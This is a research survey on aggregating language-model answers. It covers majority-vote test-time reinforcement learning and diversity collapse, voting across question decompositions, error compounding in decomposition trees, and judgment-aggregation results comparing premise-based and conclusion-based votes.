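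A loss of variety also appears when researchers count solved problems instead of approaches. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises accuracy on a single attempt but often lowers the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts. Single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems largely levels off after the first few passes through the data, so further training mostly reduces variety.

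### Training on the model's own majority answers

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, rewards a model for matching a majority vote instead of a known answer. The model answers a question 64 times, and the majority answer becomes the label. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise. The model then trains on 32 of the solutions, and the next round starts from the updated model. Training on the AIME 2024 questions without their answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained model's single samples were more accurate than a 64-sample vote of the original model. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others.

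This feeds the vote back into the probabilities that produced it. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the effect for a question with two possible answers and three samples per round. If the correct answer has probability $p$, a correct sample earns a reward when at least one of the other two agrees with it, which has probability $1-(1-p)^2$. For a wrong sample the probability is $1-p^2$. The difference is $2p-1$, and the average push toward the correct answer, on the log-odds scale, is

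$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The factor $2p-1$ also determines whether extra votes help. Unlike voting, training changes $p$. The push is +0.048 when $p$ is 60% and −0.048 when it is 40%, so a model that starts slightly below one half moves further down, and its next vote is more likely to be wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all rewards drawn from a model's own outputs sharpen its initial preferences in this way.

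A wrong label can still give most samples the correct reward, which limits the harm it does. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Suppose that, of ten samples, three end in a wrong 24, one in the correct 14 and six in six other wrong numbers. The label is 24, but the six other wrong answers correctly receive a reward of zero, so six of the ten rewards are right. On AIME 2024, the labels were initially right for 37% of the questions and the rewards for 92% of the samples. However, every positive reward in the example goes to the wrong answer, so the improvement must come from questions with a correct majority or from skills that carry over between questions.

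The narrowing is clearest in experiments by Zhou, Liang and colleagues. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of AIME 2024 problems with a single sample and 32.4% with at least one of 16 samples. After TTRL on these 30 problems, both figures were 16.7%. Every sample was now correct on five problems and wrong on the other 25, so further voting could not improve accuracy. When they trained the same model on MATH-500, the share of wrongly decided questions with at least one correct sample fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between steps 40 and 105.

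A rising average can hide such losses. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems in three small models. They classed 44.5% of the problems as solvable from the start, 21.6% as degraded by training and only 0.7% as newly learned. On MATH-500, 53.8% of the problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, even though its score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, while only 0.8% degraded for the stronger Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-3B must still have solved some of its degraded problems, because the other 46.2% could not account for a score of 52.1%. But on problems that ended badly, the correct answer often won the vote early in training and hardly ever did later.

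Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that when two answers start with similar probabilities, random variation in the first few rounds largely decides which one takes over. In one simulated case, the answer that started second won 30% of the runs. In their training experiments, no answer that reached a probability of 95% was later overtaken on any of the 1,792 questions. The models answered these multiple-choice questions with a single token, so the result may not carry over exactly to long reasoning paths.

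In the worst case, a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding attributes this to features that problems share inside the network, such as a preference for a certain number or format. Each problem supplies only a small part of the training signal for its own answer, but all of them strengthen the shared preference, which has more time to grow when there are many problems. This fits experiments by He and colleagues, in which training was stable with up to 128 problems and consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Stable training can still make a model's samples less varied, as results on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 show.

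To counter the narrowing, Zhou, Liang and colleagues take the solutions that agree with the majority and give larger rewards to those that least resemble the rest. They also adjust the training so that rare solutions survive longer. On AIME 2024 their version reached 20.6% with one sample and 40.9% within 16, and the share of pairs of correct solutions that took different approaches doubled to 22.2%. This is only modest evidence of new strategies, because the share comes from 51 pairs and the method measures resemblance by embedding distance, which is a poor guide to approach. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with an outside tool, so that a popular wrong answer can be replaced as the label.

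## How is a vote across decompositions run, and how much does it gain?

A vote across decompositions splits the question in several ways and takes one answer from each, so the variation is planned rather than left to chance as in resampling. Few studies have tested this directly. The clearest test is in *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026), a paper on a system of the same name that answers multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. Using three decompositions per question instead of one raised the system's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and multiplied its cost by 2.6.

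### From one question to several trees

One of Kim and colleagues' example questions asks when the battle at the birthplace of the performer of an album called *III* began. Hi-Q splits such a question in two around a *pivot*, a fact the second half depends on. If the pivot is the performer, the system first finds out who performed the album, then when the battle at that person's birthplace began. If the pivot is the birthplace, it first finds out where the performer was born, then when the battle there began. For the voting test, the model wrote up to three opening splits per question, each with a different pivot.

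Trees with different pivots are still not independent. Both trees here need the performer's name, so a wrong name would ruin both. This is hard to avoid when a question is a chain of facts, because every split needs the same intermediate facts. The bakery problem allows splits that differ more, because counting trays avoids a multiplication that counting rolls requires. The same model also writes all the splits, so it can repeat a misreading of the question in every tree.

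The model then checks each split against the question it came from for conditions it has added, dropped or put in the wrong order. Hi-Q allows one repair and abandons the split if that fails. On three benchmarks, the check led to a repair in 14.8% to 18.8% of the cases that needed splitting. But removing the check lowered the score on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions with two to four steps, by only 0.7 points on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

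A split can pass this check and still produce a wrong answer. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes an example from its method, Atom of Thoughts, which solves sub-questions and merges them into a simpler question. The original question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, and the split had one sub-question for each plant, with nothing missing. The model answered yes to both, although the genus is called Cupressus in the text it cited, so its final answer was wrong. Another tree that read that text the same way would have made the same mistake.

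Hi-Q then solves each tree. It retrieves the five passages that best match the question and has a language model answer from them. If they don't contain the answer, it splits the question, solves the first half, and uses the result to phrase the search for the second. The halves can split again, down to four levels. In the voting test, each tree was solved separately, but all of them shared the same language model (GPT-4o-mini), search component and collection of passages. If a passage in the collection is false, every tree can rely on it, and Kim and colleagues warn that the answers will then be well supported but wrong in the same way.

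Before counting votes, a program has to merge different forms of the same answer. For mathematics, *RoiRL* (2025) does this with algebra software, and *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses a language model. For database questions, *ReToolSQL* (2026) runs 16 candidate SQL queries, discards those that return nothing, and groups the rest by result. Discarding empty results removes many broken queries, but it also removes the correct votes when the true answer is that no record matches. Merging and filtering rules like these apply to all the trees, so a flaw in one can distort every vote at once.

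Ties are common in these votes because trees take a lot of compute, so there are usually only two or three of them. *ReToolSQL* breaks a tie in favor of the earliest candidate, *RoiRL* picks at random, and Hi-Q has a judge model choose. A wrong answer that wins outright is a bigger problem. *ReToolSQL* relies on wrong queries returning different results, which splits their votes, but wrong answers sometimes agree. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), three runs of Google's Gemini often misread a video in the same way, such as by counting something twice because it appeared in two shots. Their majority vote scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single ordinary call.

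### How errors add up inside a tree

A decomposition tree gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a final answer requires five sub-answers, each correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are correct with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. With ten sub-answers, the probability is 60%. The system also has to split the question and combine the results correctly.

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, put these factors into one formula. In simplified notation, the accuracy of a tree is

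$$A_{\text{tree}} = d \cdot m \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{w} a_i$$

where $d$ is the probability of a correct split, $m$ is the probability of a correct merge, and $a_i$ is the probability that the model answers sub-question $i$ of $w$ correctly. If the model splits a sub-question again, the same formula gives its $a_i$. Splitting is worthwhile when $A_{\text{tree}}$ is higher than the accuracy of a direct answer. Suppose $d$ and $m$ are both 97% and there are five sub-questions at 95%. The tree is then right 73% of the time, which is an improvement for a model that answers directly with 65% accuracy and a loss for one that does so with 80%.

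Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues derive two necessary conditions for the tree to beat a direct answer. Splitting and merging must together succeed more often than a direct answer does, and every sub-question must be easier for the model than the original question. Both follow because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. The conditions are not sufficient. The model with 80% direct accuracy meets both, since splitting and merging together succeed 94% of the time and it answers each sub-question correctly 95% of the time, but it still does worse with the tree.

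Direct accuracy usually falls as a problem gets longer, so splitting the problem should be more accurate beyond some length. The researchers looked for that length with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on two artificial tasks. The first task was to join a particular letter from each word in a list. A single tree overtook the direct methods between 20 and 50 words when the prompt included examples of the task, and between 10 and 20 when it included only generic examples. The second task was to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, and the tree overtook the direct methods between five and seven words. To match the tree's computation, the researchers allowed the direct methods several samples per problem and had the model choose the most consistent answer. Real questions seldom divide as cleanly as word lists, so these lengths probably don't apply to them.

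The formula assumes that any wrong sub-answer makes the final answer wrong, but a model can sometimes correct one. The merging prompt in these experiments invited the model to correct mistakes. Sometimes a sub-question lacked its data, such as an instruction to reverse a list with no list attached, and the model solved the whole problem directly. This can produce a correct final answer, but in a vote such a tree is in effect another direct answer and may share the errors of direct answers.

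Splitting questions that don't need it lowers accuracy. On a sample of 300 questions, Hi-Q's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 57.3% when Kim and colleagues made it split every question. *DecoSearch* (2026), a system that turns ordinary questions into SQL queries, lost 10.65 points on 770 questions when it had to decompose all of them, but only 1.43 when it decomposed none. A vote across decompositions therefore starts at a disadvantage to a direct answer on easy questions, because it may first have to make up the accuracy lost by splitting them.

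The compounding also determines how much several trees can help. Suppose three trees each need five sub-answers, each sub-answer is right 95% of the time, and splitting and merging add no errors. If the trees share no sub-answers, at least two of the three are right 87% of the time. That figure falls to 83% if all three trees share three sub-answers, and to 77%, the same as for one tree, if they share all five. A system that stores sub-answers and reuses them across trees therefore saves money but reduces the gain from voting.

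### What Hi-Q gained from two or three decompositions

Kim and colleagues ran the voting test on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, with the benchmark's full collection of about 139,000 passages. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer.

| Decompositions | Exact match | Partial-credit score | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.4 | 50.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 51.4 | 1.8 |
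| 3 | 39.0 | 52.2 | 2.6 |

The gain from three decompositions is 16 questions in 1,000, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it. Whether it could be chance depends on how many answers the vote changed. If the vote switched 60 answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, a net difference of at least 16 would arise about 5% of the time. With more changes, a difference that large would arise by chance more often.

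The judge makes the result harder to interpret. Two votes that disagree are tied, so counting alone can't explain the rise from 37.4 to 38.3 with two trees. The gain must come from the judge's choices, from second trees better than the first, or from chance. With three trees, two can outvote the third, but the judge still decides whenever all three differ.

The average may also understate the gain on questions that were split. Hi-Q normally splits a question only if the first passages it retrieves don't contain the answer, which happened on about 45% of MuSiQue questions in the paper's general statistics. If the voting test followed the same rule, more than half of the questions never had a second decomposition, and the gain on the others was about 3.5 points.

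Kim and colleagues attribute the small gain to errors in the first split rarely reaching the final answer. When Hi-Q can't answer a sub-question from the passages, it marks the sub-question as unresolved instead of guessing, and a further split or the check can then make up for the bad split. As some support for this, Hi-Q declined to answer 49 of 50 questions that the researchers had altered to have no answer. But more than 60% of its answers in the voting test didn't match the reference, so some errors do get through. The trees may also fail on the same questions because the search misses the same passage. In a separate analysis of MuSiQue questions that needed splitting, Hi-Q's sub-questions turned up all the necessary passages for only 57.7% of the questions, even on a cleaned subset. It is unknown whether a different pivot would have found the rest.

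The test doesn't show that using different decompositions caused the gain, because it has no control that uses the same budget to resample one decomposition. Three runs of one decomposition, with some randomness in the wording, might have done as well. Hi-Q ran at temperature zero, so its results don't test this. Hi-Q uses one decomposition by default, which seems reasonable at these prices. Changes within the tree had larger effects. In tests on smaller collections, choosing each split based on the search results, instead of fixing the whole plan at the start, added 6.4 points.

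### Votes over sampled splits and reworded questions

An older experiment used more votes but didn't control how the decompositions differed. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, had an OpenAI model write a chain of sub-questions and used a Google search to help answer each one. They sampled up to 15 chains per question and took the majority answer. On average across seven multi-hop datasets, voting over five chains scored about 1.0 point more than using a single chain, and voting over 15 scored about 2.2 points more. The gain from 15 chains ranged from nothing on QuaRTz, a set of two-choice science questions, to 5.3 points on StrategyQA.

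The correct answer was often among the sampled answers but lost the vote. On HotpotQA, a vote of five chains scored 51.3, while always choosing the best of the five answers would have scored 68.0. The best-of-five score on StrategyQA was 94.4, but it is much less informative because five random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 97% of the time. The chains came from ordinary sampling, so some may have contained the same sub-questions in different words.

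A related method takes the vote over different interpretations of the question. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question. A model answered all three, and the majority decided. They did this because many such questions are ambiguous; they judged 33% of a sample from BoolQ, a widely used question set, to be ambiguous. They conclude that voting over interpretations works better than voting over three different models. For the GPT models, the vote over interpretations scored on average 1.35 points below its best member, and the vote over models scored 3.73 points below.

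That comparison doesn't show whether either vote beats simply asking the question. For GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, the interpretation vote often did no better than simply asking.

| Dataset | Original question | Best interpretation | Vote over three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| StrategyQA | 74.9% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 68.5% | 79.1% | 81.8% |

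On the first two datasets, every interpretation did worse than the original wording, perhaps because the rewriting had changed the question. The procedure has no step like Hi-Q's check to catch this. Rosales and Miret report much larger gains for Meta's Llama models, but some of these can't come from voting alone. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 scored 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% on the three interpretations and 53.8% with the vote. A vote can return a correct answer only if at least one voter gave it, so these three could reach at most 23.8%, the sum of their scores. The answer-extraction program must have treated the vote differently. The study also has no control that samples the original question repeatedly.

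### Do direct and decomposed answers fail on the same questions?

A decomposition that is no more accurate than a direct answer can still contribute to a vote if it fails on different questions. In a small test in *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about a US government database of bridges and had language models turn them into SQL. In the direct condition, the model wrote one query. In the selective condition, a manager model decided which questions to decompose, and in the forced condition, the manager was told to decompose by default. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 mini.

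| | Selective | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| Questions decomposed | 10 | 72 |
| Both methods right | 84 | 80 |
| Both methods wrong | 13 | 9 |
| Only the direct query right | 2 | 6 |
| Only the managed query right | 1 | 5 |

In the selective condition, both methods failed on 13 of the 14 questions that the direct method got wrong. This overlap is weak evidence that decomposition repeats the same errors, because the manager decomposed only 10 of the 100 questions. On the other 90, the comparison is mostly between the direct method and itself.

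The forced condition is more informative. The managed system got 5 of the 14 questions that the direct method failed right, but it failed 6 that the direct method got right. If their errors were independent, two methods with failure rates of 14% and 15% would both fail on about two questions, but here both failed on nine. Some of that overlap is expected because some questions are harder than others. Someone who always knew which of the two queries to trust would have scored 91%, against 86% for the direct method alone. Liao and colleagues didn't take a vote, and their sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect of forced decomposition runs from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 5.5.

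The splits rarely caused the errors. Human raters found 96.9% of 258 sub-questions valid, and many of the errors arose when the system combined the parts. One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges and each state's national rank by average bridge age. The system first cut the list to 15 states and then ranked them only against each other. Forced decomposition also took 20.3 seconds per question, compared with 6.1 for a direct query.

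### What should the vote be compared with?

The measured gain depends on the baseline. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) shows this for systems in which a language model reads several candidate answers and writes a final one. (This Kim is not an author of the *Hi-Q* paper.) The study compares four conditions, in which the final model receives no candidates, one candidate with the other slots empty, one candidate copied into every slot, or several separately generated candidates. The third condition, a *duplicate control*, fills the same space as the separately generated candidates but adds no new answer.

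On 100 multi-hop questions with candidates from two models, separate candidates scored 9.3 points higher than duplicates, mostly because copying a candidate made the final model less accurate. Separate candidates scored only 1.0 point higher than a single candidate and 3.0 points lower than no candidates, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The effect of copying isn't constant, as accuracy on 200 questions from FRAMES, another multi-hop benchmark, shows.

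| Source of candidates | None | One | One, copied three times | Three separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 46.5% | 45.2% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Stronger models | 46.5% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

With weaker candidates, three separate answers beat the duplicate control but lost to both other baselines. Yoran and colleagues found something similar when they also had a second model read the sub-questions and answers from five chains. On HotpotQA, this model scored 57.0, compared with 51.3 for voting, but it scored 56.4 when it read only one chain, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding the second model. The extra chains helped more on StrategyQA, where it scored 73.6 with five chains and 70.0 with one.

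Copies have no such effect on a plain vote count, since three copies of an answer just produce that answer. A vote across decompositions should be compared with a vote across several runs of one decomposition, each with fresh random draws. If the different decompositions do better, the variation between them must be contributing to the gain. Both votes need the same tie-breaking rule, because otherwise the gain could come from a good judge.

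A second control should spend the same budget on direct answers. One Hi-Q tree takes about 7.6 model calls on a MuSiQue question in the paper's smaller test collection, so three trees at 2.6 times the compute come to roughly 20 calls. That would allow a sizable vote among direct answers, although calls differ in length, so a fair test would match tokens. This control matters because *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one model working alone did at least as well as systems that divide a question among several agents, given the same number of reasoning tokens. The paper's explanation is that information can be lost at each handoff because agents pass on only part of what they have read. This result is about single answers and doesn't rule out a benefit from voting over several.

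Outside question answering, one comparison does hold the number of calls fixed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared judging proofs with 12 different prompts, each checking a different aspect of correctness, against running the best single prompt 12 times. The different prompts gave more accurate verdicts, and the verdicts changed less from run to run. Putting all 12 sets of instructions into one prompt did about as well as a basic prompt, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the checks separate. Lee and colleagues' experiment with different solution plans suggests a similar benefit for mathematics problems. Neither experiment varied how a multi-hop question is split into sub-questions, and different splits often need the same facts.

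## What does a vote on final answers hide about the premises?

Two decomposition trees that end in the same answer each add a vote for it, even if their premises contradict each other. Courts and committees face a similar problem, which gave rise to judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can combine yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, traces interest in the field to legal scholars who noticed that a panel of judges can reach one verdict by voting on the verdict itself and the opposite one by voting on the reasons for it.

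### Seven councilors and a harbor

*Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2011) gives the example of a city council deciding whether to build a new harbor site. The project qualifies for public funding if and only if two premises are true: existing sites cannot meet the demand, and construction would not badly affect a nearby marine reserve. The seven members judge as follows.

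| Members | Is there enough demand? | Is the reserve safe? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 6, 7 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5 to 2 | Yes, 5 to 2 | No, 4 to 3 |

Although each member's views are consistent, the council as a whole accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox.

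The dilemma arises because the two majorities consist of different people. If $a$ of $N$ voters accept one premise and $b$ accept the other, at least $a+b-N$ must accept both, and in this example that minimum is only three. If each of two premises wins more than three quarters of the votes, a majority must accept both, so the dilemma can't occur. With five premises, each would need more than 90% to rule it out this way.

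Reasoning paths can split in the same way. Suppose a shop gives refunds on items returned unopened within 30 days. A customer bought a kettle on January 30 and returned it on February 28, having opened the delivery box but not the kettle's own packaging. We ask a model seven times whether the customer is due a refund. In three paths, the model counts 29 days, treats the kettle as unopened and answers yes. In two, it counts the days correctly but treats the kettle as opened, so it answers no. In the last two, it treats the kettle as unopened but miscounts the days as 31, so it also answers no.

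Self-consistency returns "no" with an agreement rate of 57%, although each condition separately has the support of five of the seven paths. Of the four paths that answer "no", two say the kettle came back in time but opened, and two say it came back late but unopened. The vote count records four matching answers but not their disagreement on both premises. A premise-based vote would have returned "yes", which is correct.

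*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) shows that for connected questions like these, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, follow the majority on every proposition, and always produce a consistent result. A conclusion-based vote avoids this conflict by making no collective judgment on the premises, while a premise-based vote avoids it by ignoring how many voters accept the conclusion.

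It is hard to say how often the two votes disagree in practice. If each voter is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on two premises, the frequency of disagreement approaches 25% as the group grows. If every probability distribution over those combinations is equally likely instead, the frequency is 12.5%. List gives both figures but warns that they don't show how common such disagreement is among real groups, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) also calls its practical importance unclear.

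### When both premises are true

To compare the two votes as ways of finding the truth, suppose that both premises are true and that each path judges each of them correctly 70% of the time. Suppose also that a mistake on one premise makes a mistake on the other no more likely. A path then accepts both premises, and so reaches the correct conclusion, with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

Each path is correct well over half the time on each premise but slightly less than half the time on the conclusion. By Condorcet's theorem, adding votes makes the premise-based vote more accurate and the conclusion-based vote less accurate.

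| Votes | Premise-based vote is right | Conclusion-based vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 61% | 49% |
| 11 | 85% | 47% |
| 101 | over 99% | 42% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 26% |

The conclusion-based vote gets worse slowly because 49% is close to one half. List uses an accuracy of 65% per premise, which gives each voter an accuracy of only 42.25% on the conclusion. A conclusion-based vote among 101 voters is then right only about 6% of the time.

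*Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2010) derives the accuracy voters need for a large group to succeed when both premises are true. A premise-based vote needs more than 50% accuracy per premise, and a conclusion-based vote needs more than $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%. The conclusion-based threshold rises with the number of premises, to 79% for three and 84% for four. Even a model that is right 95% of the time on each premise will be right less than half the time on the conclusion if there are fourteen premises.

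The researchers also examine a compromise rule. It accepts the conclusion if, for each premise, the votes for that premise plus the votes for the conclusion exceed the number of voters. In the harbor case, 5 + 3 = 8, which is more than 7, so the council would build. In a large group, this rule needs voters to be right about 62% of the time on each premise. In their calculations, the choice of procedure hardly matters once voters are right about 80% of the time on each of two premises.

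This calculation is probably too pessimistic for many questions put to language models. It assumes that every mistake about a premise leads to the same wrong answer, which is reasonable for a yes-or-no question. If the answer is a number, different mistakes usually lead to different numbers, so a correct answer with 49% of the votes wins easily. Mistakes may also cluster in the same paths, for instance when a path starts from a misreading of the question. If 30% of the paths get both premises wrong and the rest get both right, 70% reach the correct conclusion and the two kinds of vote do equally well.

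### When errors cancel

If a premise is false, the correct conclusion is "no", and a path can reach it by mistake. Suppose there is enough demand for the harbor but the reserve is in danger. A path that gets both facts wrong thinks that demand is too low and that the reserve is safe, so it still correctly advises against building. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, write the probability of a correct "no" from one voter as

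$$p^2 + p(1-p) + (1-p)^2$$

The terms cover a voter who is right about both premises, one who is right about the false premise but wrong about the true one, and one who is wrong about both. With $p$ at 70%, they add up to 0.49 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.79. If both premises are false, a voter says yes only when wrong about both, and so is right 91% of the time.

For votes of eleven, the same assumptions give these results.

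| Facts | One path | Premise-based vote | Conclusion-based vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 49% | 85% | 47% |
| One true, one false | 79% | 93% | 99% |
| Both false | 91% | 99% | over 99% |

When errors within a reasoning path cancel out, its final answer is still correct, so a conclusion-based vote benefits from such cancellation in any path. A premise-based vote benefits only if the majority is wrong about a premise and the mistake doesn't change the conclusion.

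Which vote is better overall therefore depends on how often the premises are true. In the next table, the two premises are true independently and equally often.

| Each premise is true | Premise-based, 3 votes | Conclusion-based, 3 votes | Premise-based, 11 votes | Conclusion-based, 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 90.1% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| 50% of the time | 80.7% | 80.9% | 92.5% | 86.1% |
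| 80% of the time | 69.7% | 63.3% | 88.0% | 65.8% |

These figures follow the pattern that Bovens and Rabinowicz describe in *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions* (2004). If only the final answer matters, the premise-based vote is usually better, but the conclusion-based vote can do better when there are few voters, when they are not very accurate, and when the premises are seldom true. They reach the same verdict in *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006). Votes across decompositions often meet the first condition because they have only two or three trees.

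List argues that a procedure shouldn't be judged by overall accuracy alone, because a medical test that always comes back negative is almost always right about a rare disease. In the top row of the table, each premise is true 20% of the time and both are true only 4% of the time, so a program that always answered "no" would score 96%. The conclusion-based vote of eleven scores 97.4% but recognizes only 47% of the cases where the correct answer is "yes". The premise-based vote scores slightly lower overall but recognizes 85% of those cases, so it is probably the better choice for finding rare positives.

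If the aim is to be right for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake about any premise, the premise-based vote is always at least as good as a vote on final answers. Bovens and Rabinowicz give a short proof. If more than half of the voters are right about both premises, then a majority is right about each premise, so the premise-based vote succeeds too. But a majority can be right about each premise even if fewer than half of the voters are right about both, as in the kettle example. With eleven voters who each have a 70% chance of being right about each premise, the majorities on both premises are correct 85% of the time, while a majority of voters is right about both premises only 47% of the time.

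### The best procedure for judging the whole situation

Hartmann and Sprenger consider part of the earlier comparison unfair. A plain conclusion-based vote gives no judgment on the premises, so it can't be right about them. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore compared the two approaches using a modified version, which selects a complete set of judgments only if more than half of the voters hold that exact set. If no set has a majority, the result is indeterminate, which they counted as a failure. In the harbor example, the largest group has three of seven votes, so the modified procedure would fail whatever the facts were.

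Hartmann and Sprenger instead let the most common set of judgments win, even with less than half of the votes, and break ties by a fixed rule. This makes a considerable difference in small groups. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time on each of two premises, requiring a majority gets both premises right 48.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for their version and 61.5% for the premise-based vote. In their own calculations, their version is often only marginally less reliable than the premise-based vote.

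They then prove, more generally, that if voters are right more than half the time on each premise, the premise-based vote identifies the whole situation better than any other *unbiased* procedure. A procedure is unbiased if reversing every voter's judgment on a premise also reverses the group's judgment on it, so that neither "true" nor "false" has a built-in advantage. The result holds for any number of premises and any logical rule that derives the conclusion from them.

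The proof starts from the case in which every situation is equally likely beforehand. The best guess is then the situation that makes the observed votes most probable. If $m_j$ of $N$ voters agree with a situation about premise $j$, the probability of the votes in that situation is

$$\prod_j p^{m_j}(1-p)^{N-m_j}$$

If $p$ is above one half, each factor is largest when $m_j$ is as large as possible. The best guess therefore follows the majority on every premise, as the premise-based vote does. An unbiased procedure is equally reliable in every situation, so the result holds however likely each situation is.

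The theorem assumes that the premises are logically independent, that every voter is consistent, that all voters have the same accuracy on every premise, whether it is true or false, and that their judgments are independent. Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that the premises are equally likely to be true and that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another, but Hartmann and Sprenger do not.

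Paths sampled from one prompt satisfy some of these assumptions, since they are independent and all have the same chance of being right about a given premise. But a model may be more accurate on one premise than on another. If it is right about the second only 40% of the time, adding paths to a premise-based vote makes the vote more likely to get that premise wrong, and the conclusion may then be wrong too. Voting on each premise separately corrects mistakes that only a few paths make, but not a mistake that most of them make.

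### When the answer is easier to judge than the reasons

Voters are sometimes good at judging the conclusion but poor at judging the premises. List gives the example of a board that must decide whether a space shuttle is safe. Each premise is that a particular component works, and the shuttle is safe only if every component works.

Suppose that one of three components is faulty. Each expert has a 60% chance of noticing that something is wrong, but blames the right component only 30% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. About 60% of the experts will then correctly vote that the shuttle is unsafe. If they vote on each component instead, about 70% will judge the faulty one sound and 85% will judge each of the others sound, so the premise-based result is that the shuttle is safe. Hartmann and Sprenger's theorem doesn't apply, because the experts are right about the faulty component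 less than half of the time.

The same could happen when a model checks a long proof several times. In most runs, the model might conclude that the proof fails but place the error on different lines, so a line-by-line vote would pass every line. A premise-based vote is therefore better only if the model can judge the premises reliably, and some sub-questions involve details that are harder to settle than the answer itself.

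### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Whether the reasons matter depends on what someone does with the answer. Hartmann and Sprenger imagine a council that turns down the harbor because it expects too little demand, and later learns that demand was high but the reserve was in danger. The decision was still right, and little harm was done. But if an employer rejects an unsuitable applicant for a reason that turns out to be false, the applicant can contest the decision. In the kettle example, a customer told that the return was late will check the dates, and one told that the kettle was opened will argue about the packaging.

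Even in the simple model above, many paths reach the correct answer despite misjudging a premise. When one premise is true and the other false, 79% of paths reach the correct "no", but only 49% of all paths judge both premises correctly. About 38% of the paths that answer correctly therefore misjudge at least one premise. When both premises are true, a path reaches the correct "yes" only if it judges both correctly.

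Studies suggest that language models often give correct answers with faulty reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and classed reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on a quality measure. The table shows the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
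|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 83.8% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K | 62.7% | 59.2% | 44.3% |
| ARC | 61.4% | 47.0% | 45.8% |
| Average | 69.3% | 55.2% | 50.2% |

The rate is highest on HotpotQA, where answers require facts from several documents. Qwen did worst despite being a relatively strong model, perhaps because its longer explanations left more room for mistakes. The percentages depend on the cutoff, and not every flaw in an explanation is a false premise that the answer depends on. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that paths with the right answer also have the right premises.

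Drawing more samples does not seem to prevent correct answers from resting on flawed reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions to competition problems step by step. They counted a correct answer as a *false positive* if the solution skipped an essential step, misused a rule, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but ignored minor slips that did not affect the result. One method they tested was a vote weighted by a second model's scores. Even the highest-scoring solution behind the winning answer was sometimes flawed. Drawing more samples did not substantially reduce the share of false positives.

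Some flawed solutions have no recognizable chain of premises. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes six kinds of faulty solution that end in a correct answer. In one, the "miracle step", the model reaches a crucial result or the final answer with no visible logical connection to what came before. Anyone holding a premise-based vote on such solutions would find the answer but not the judgments that should support it.

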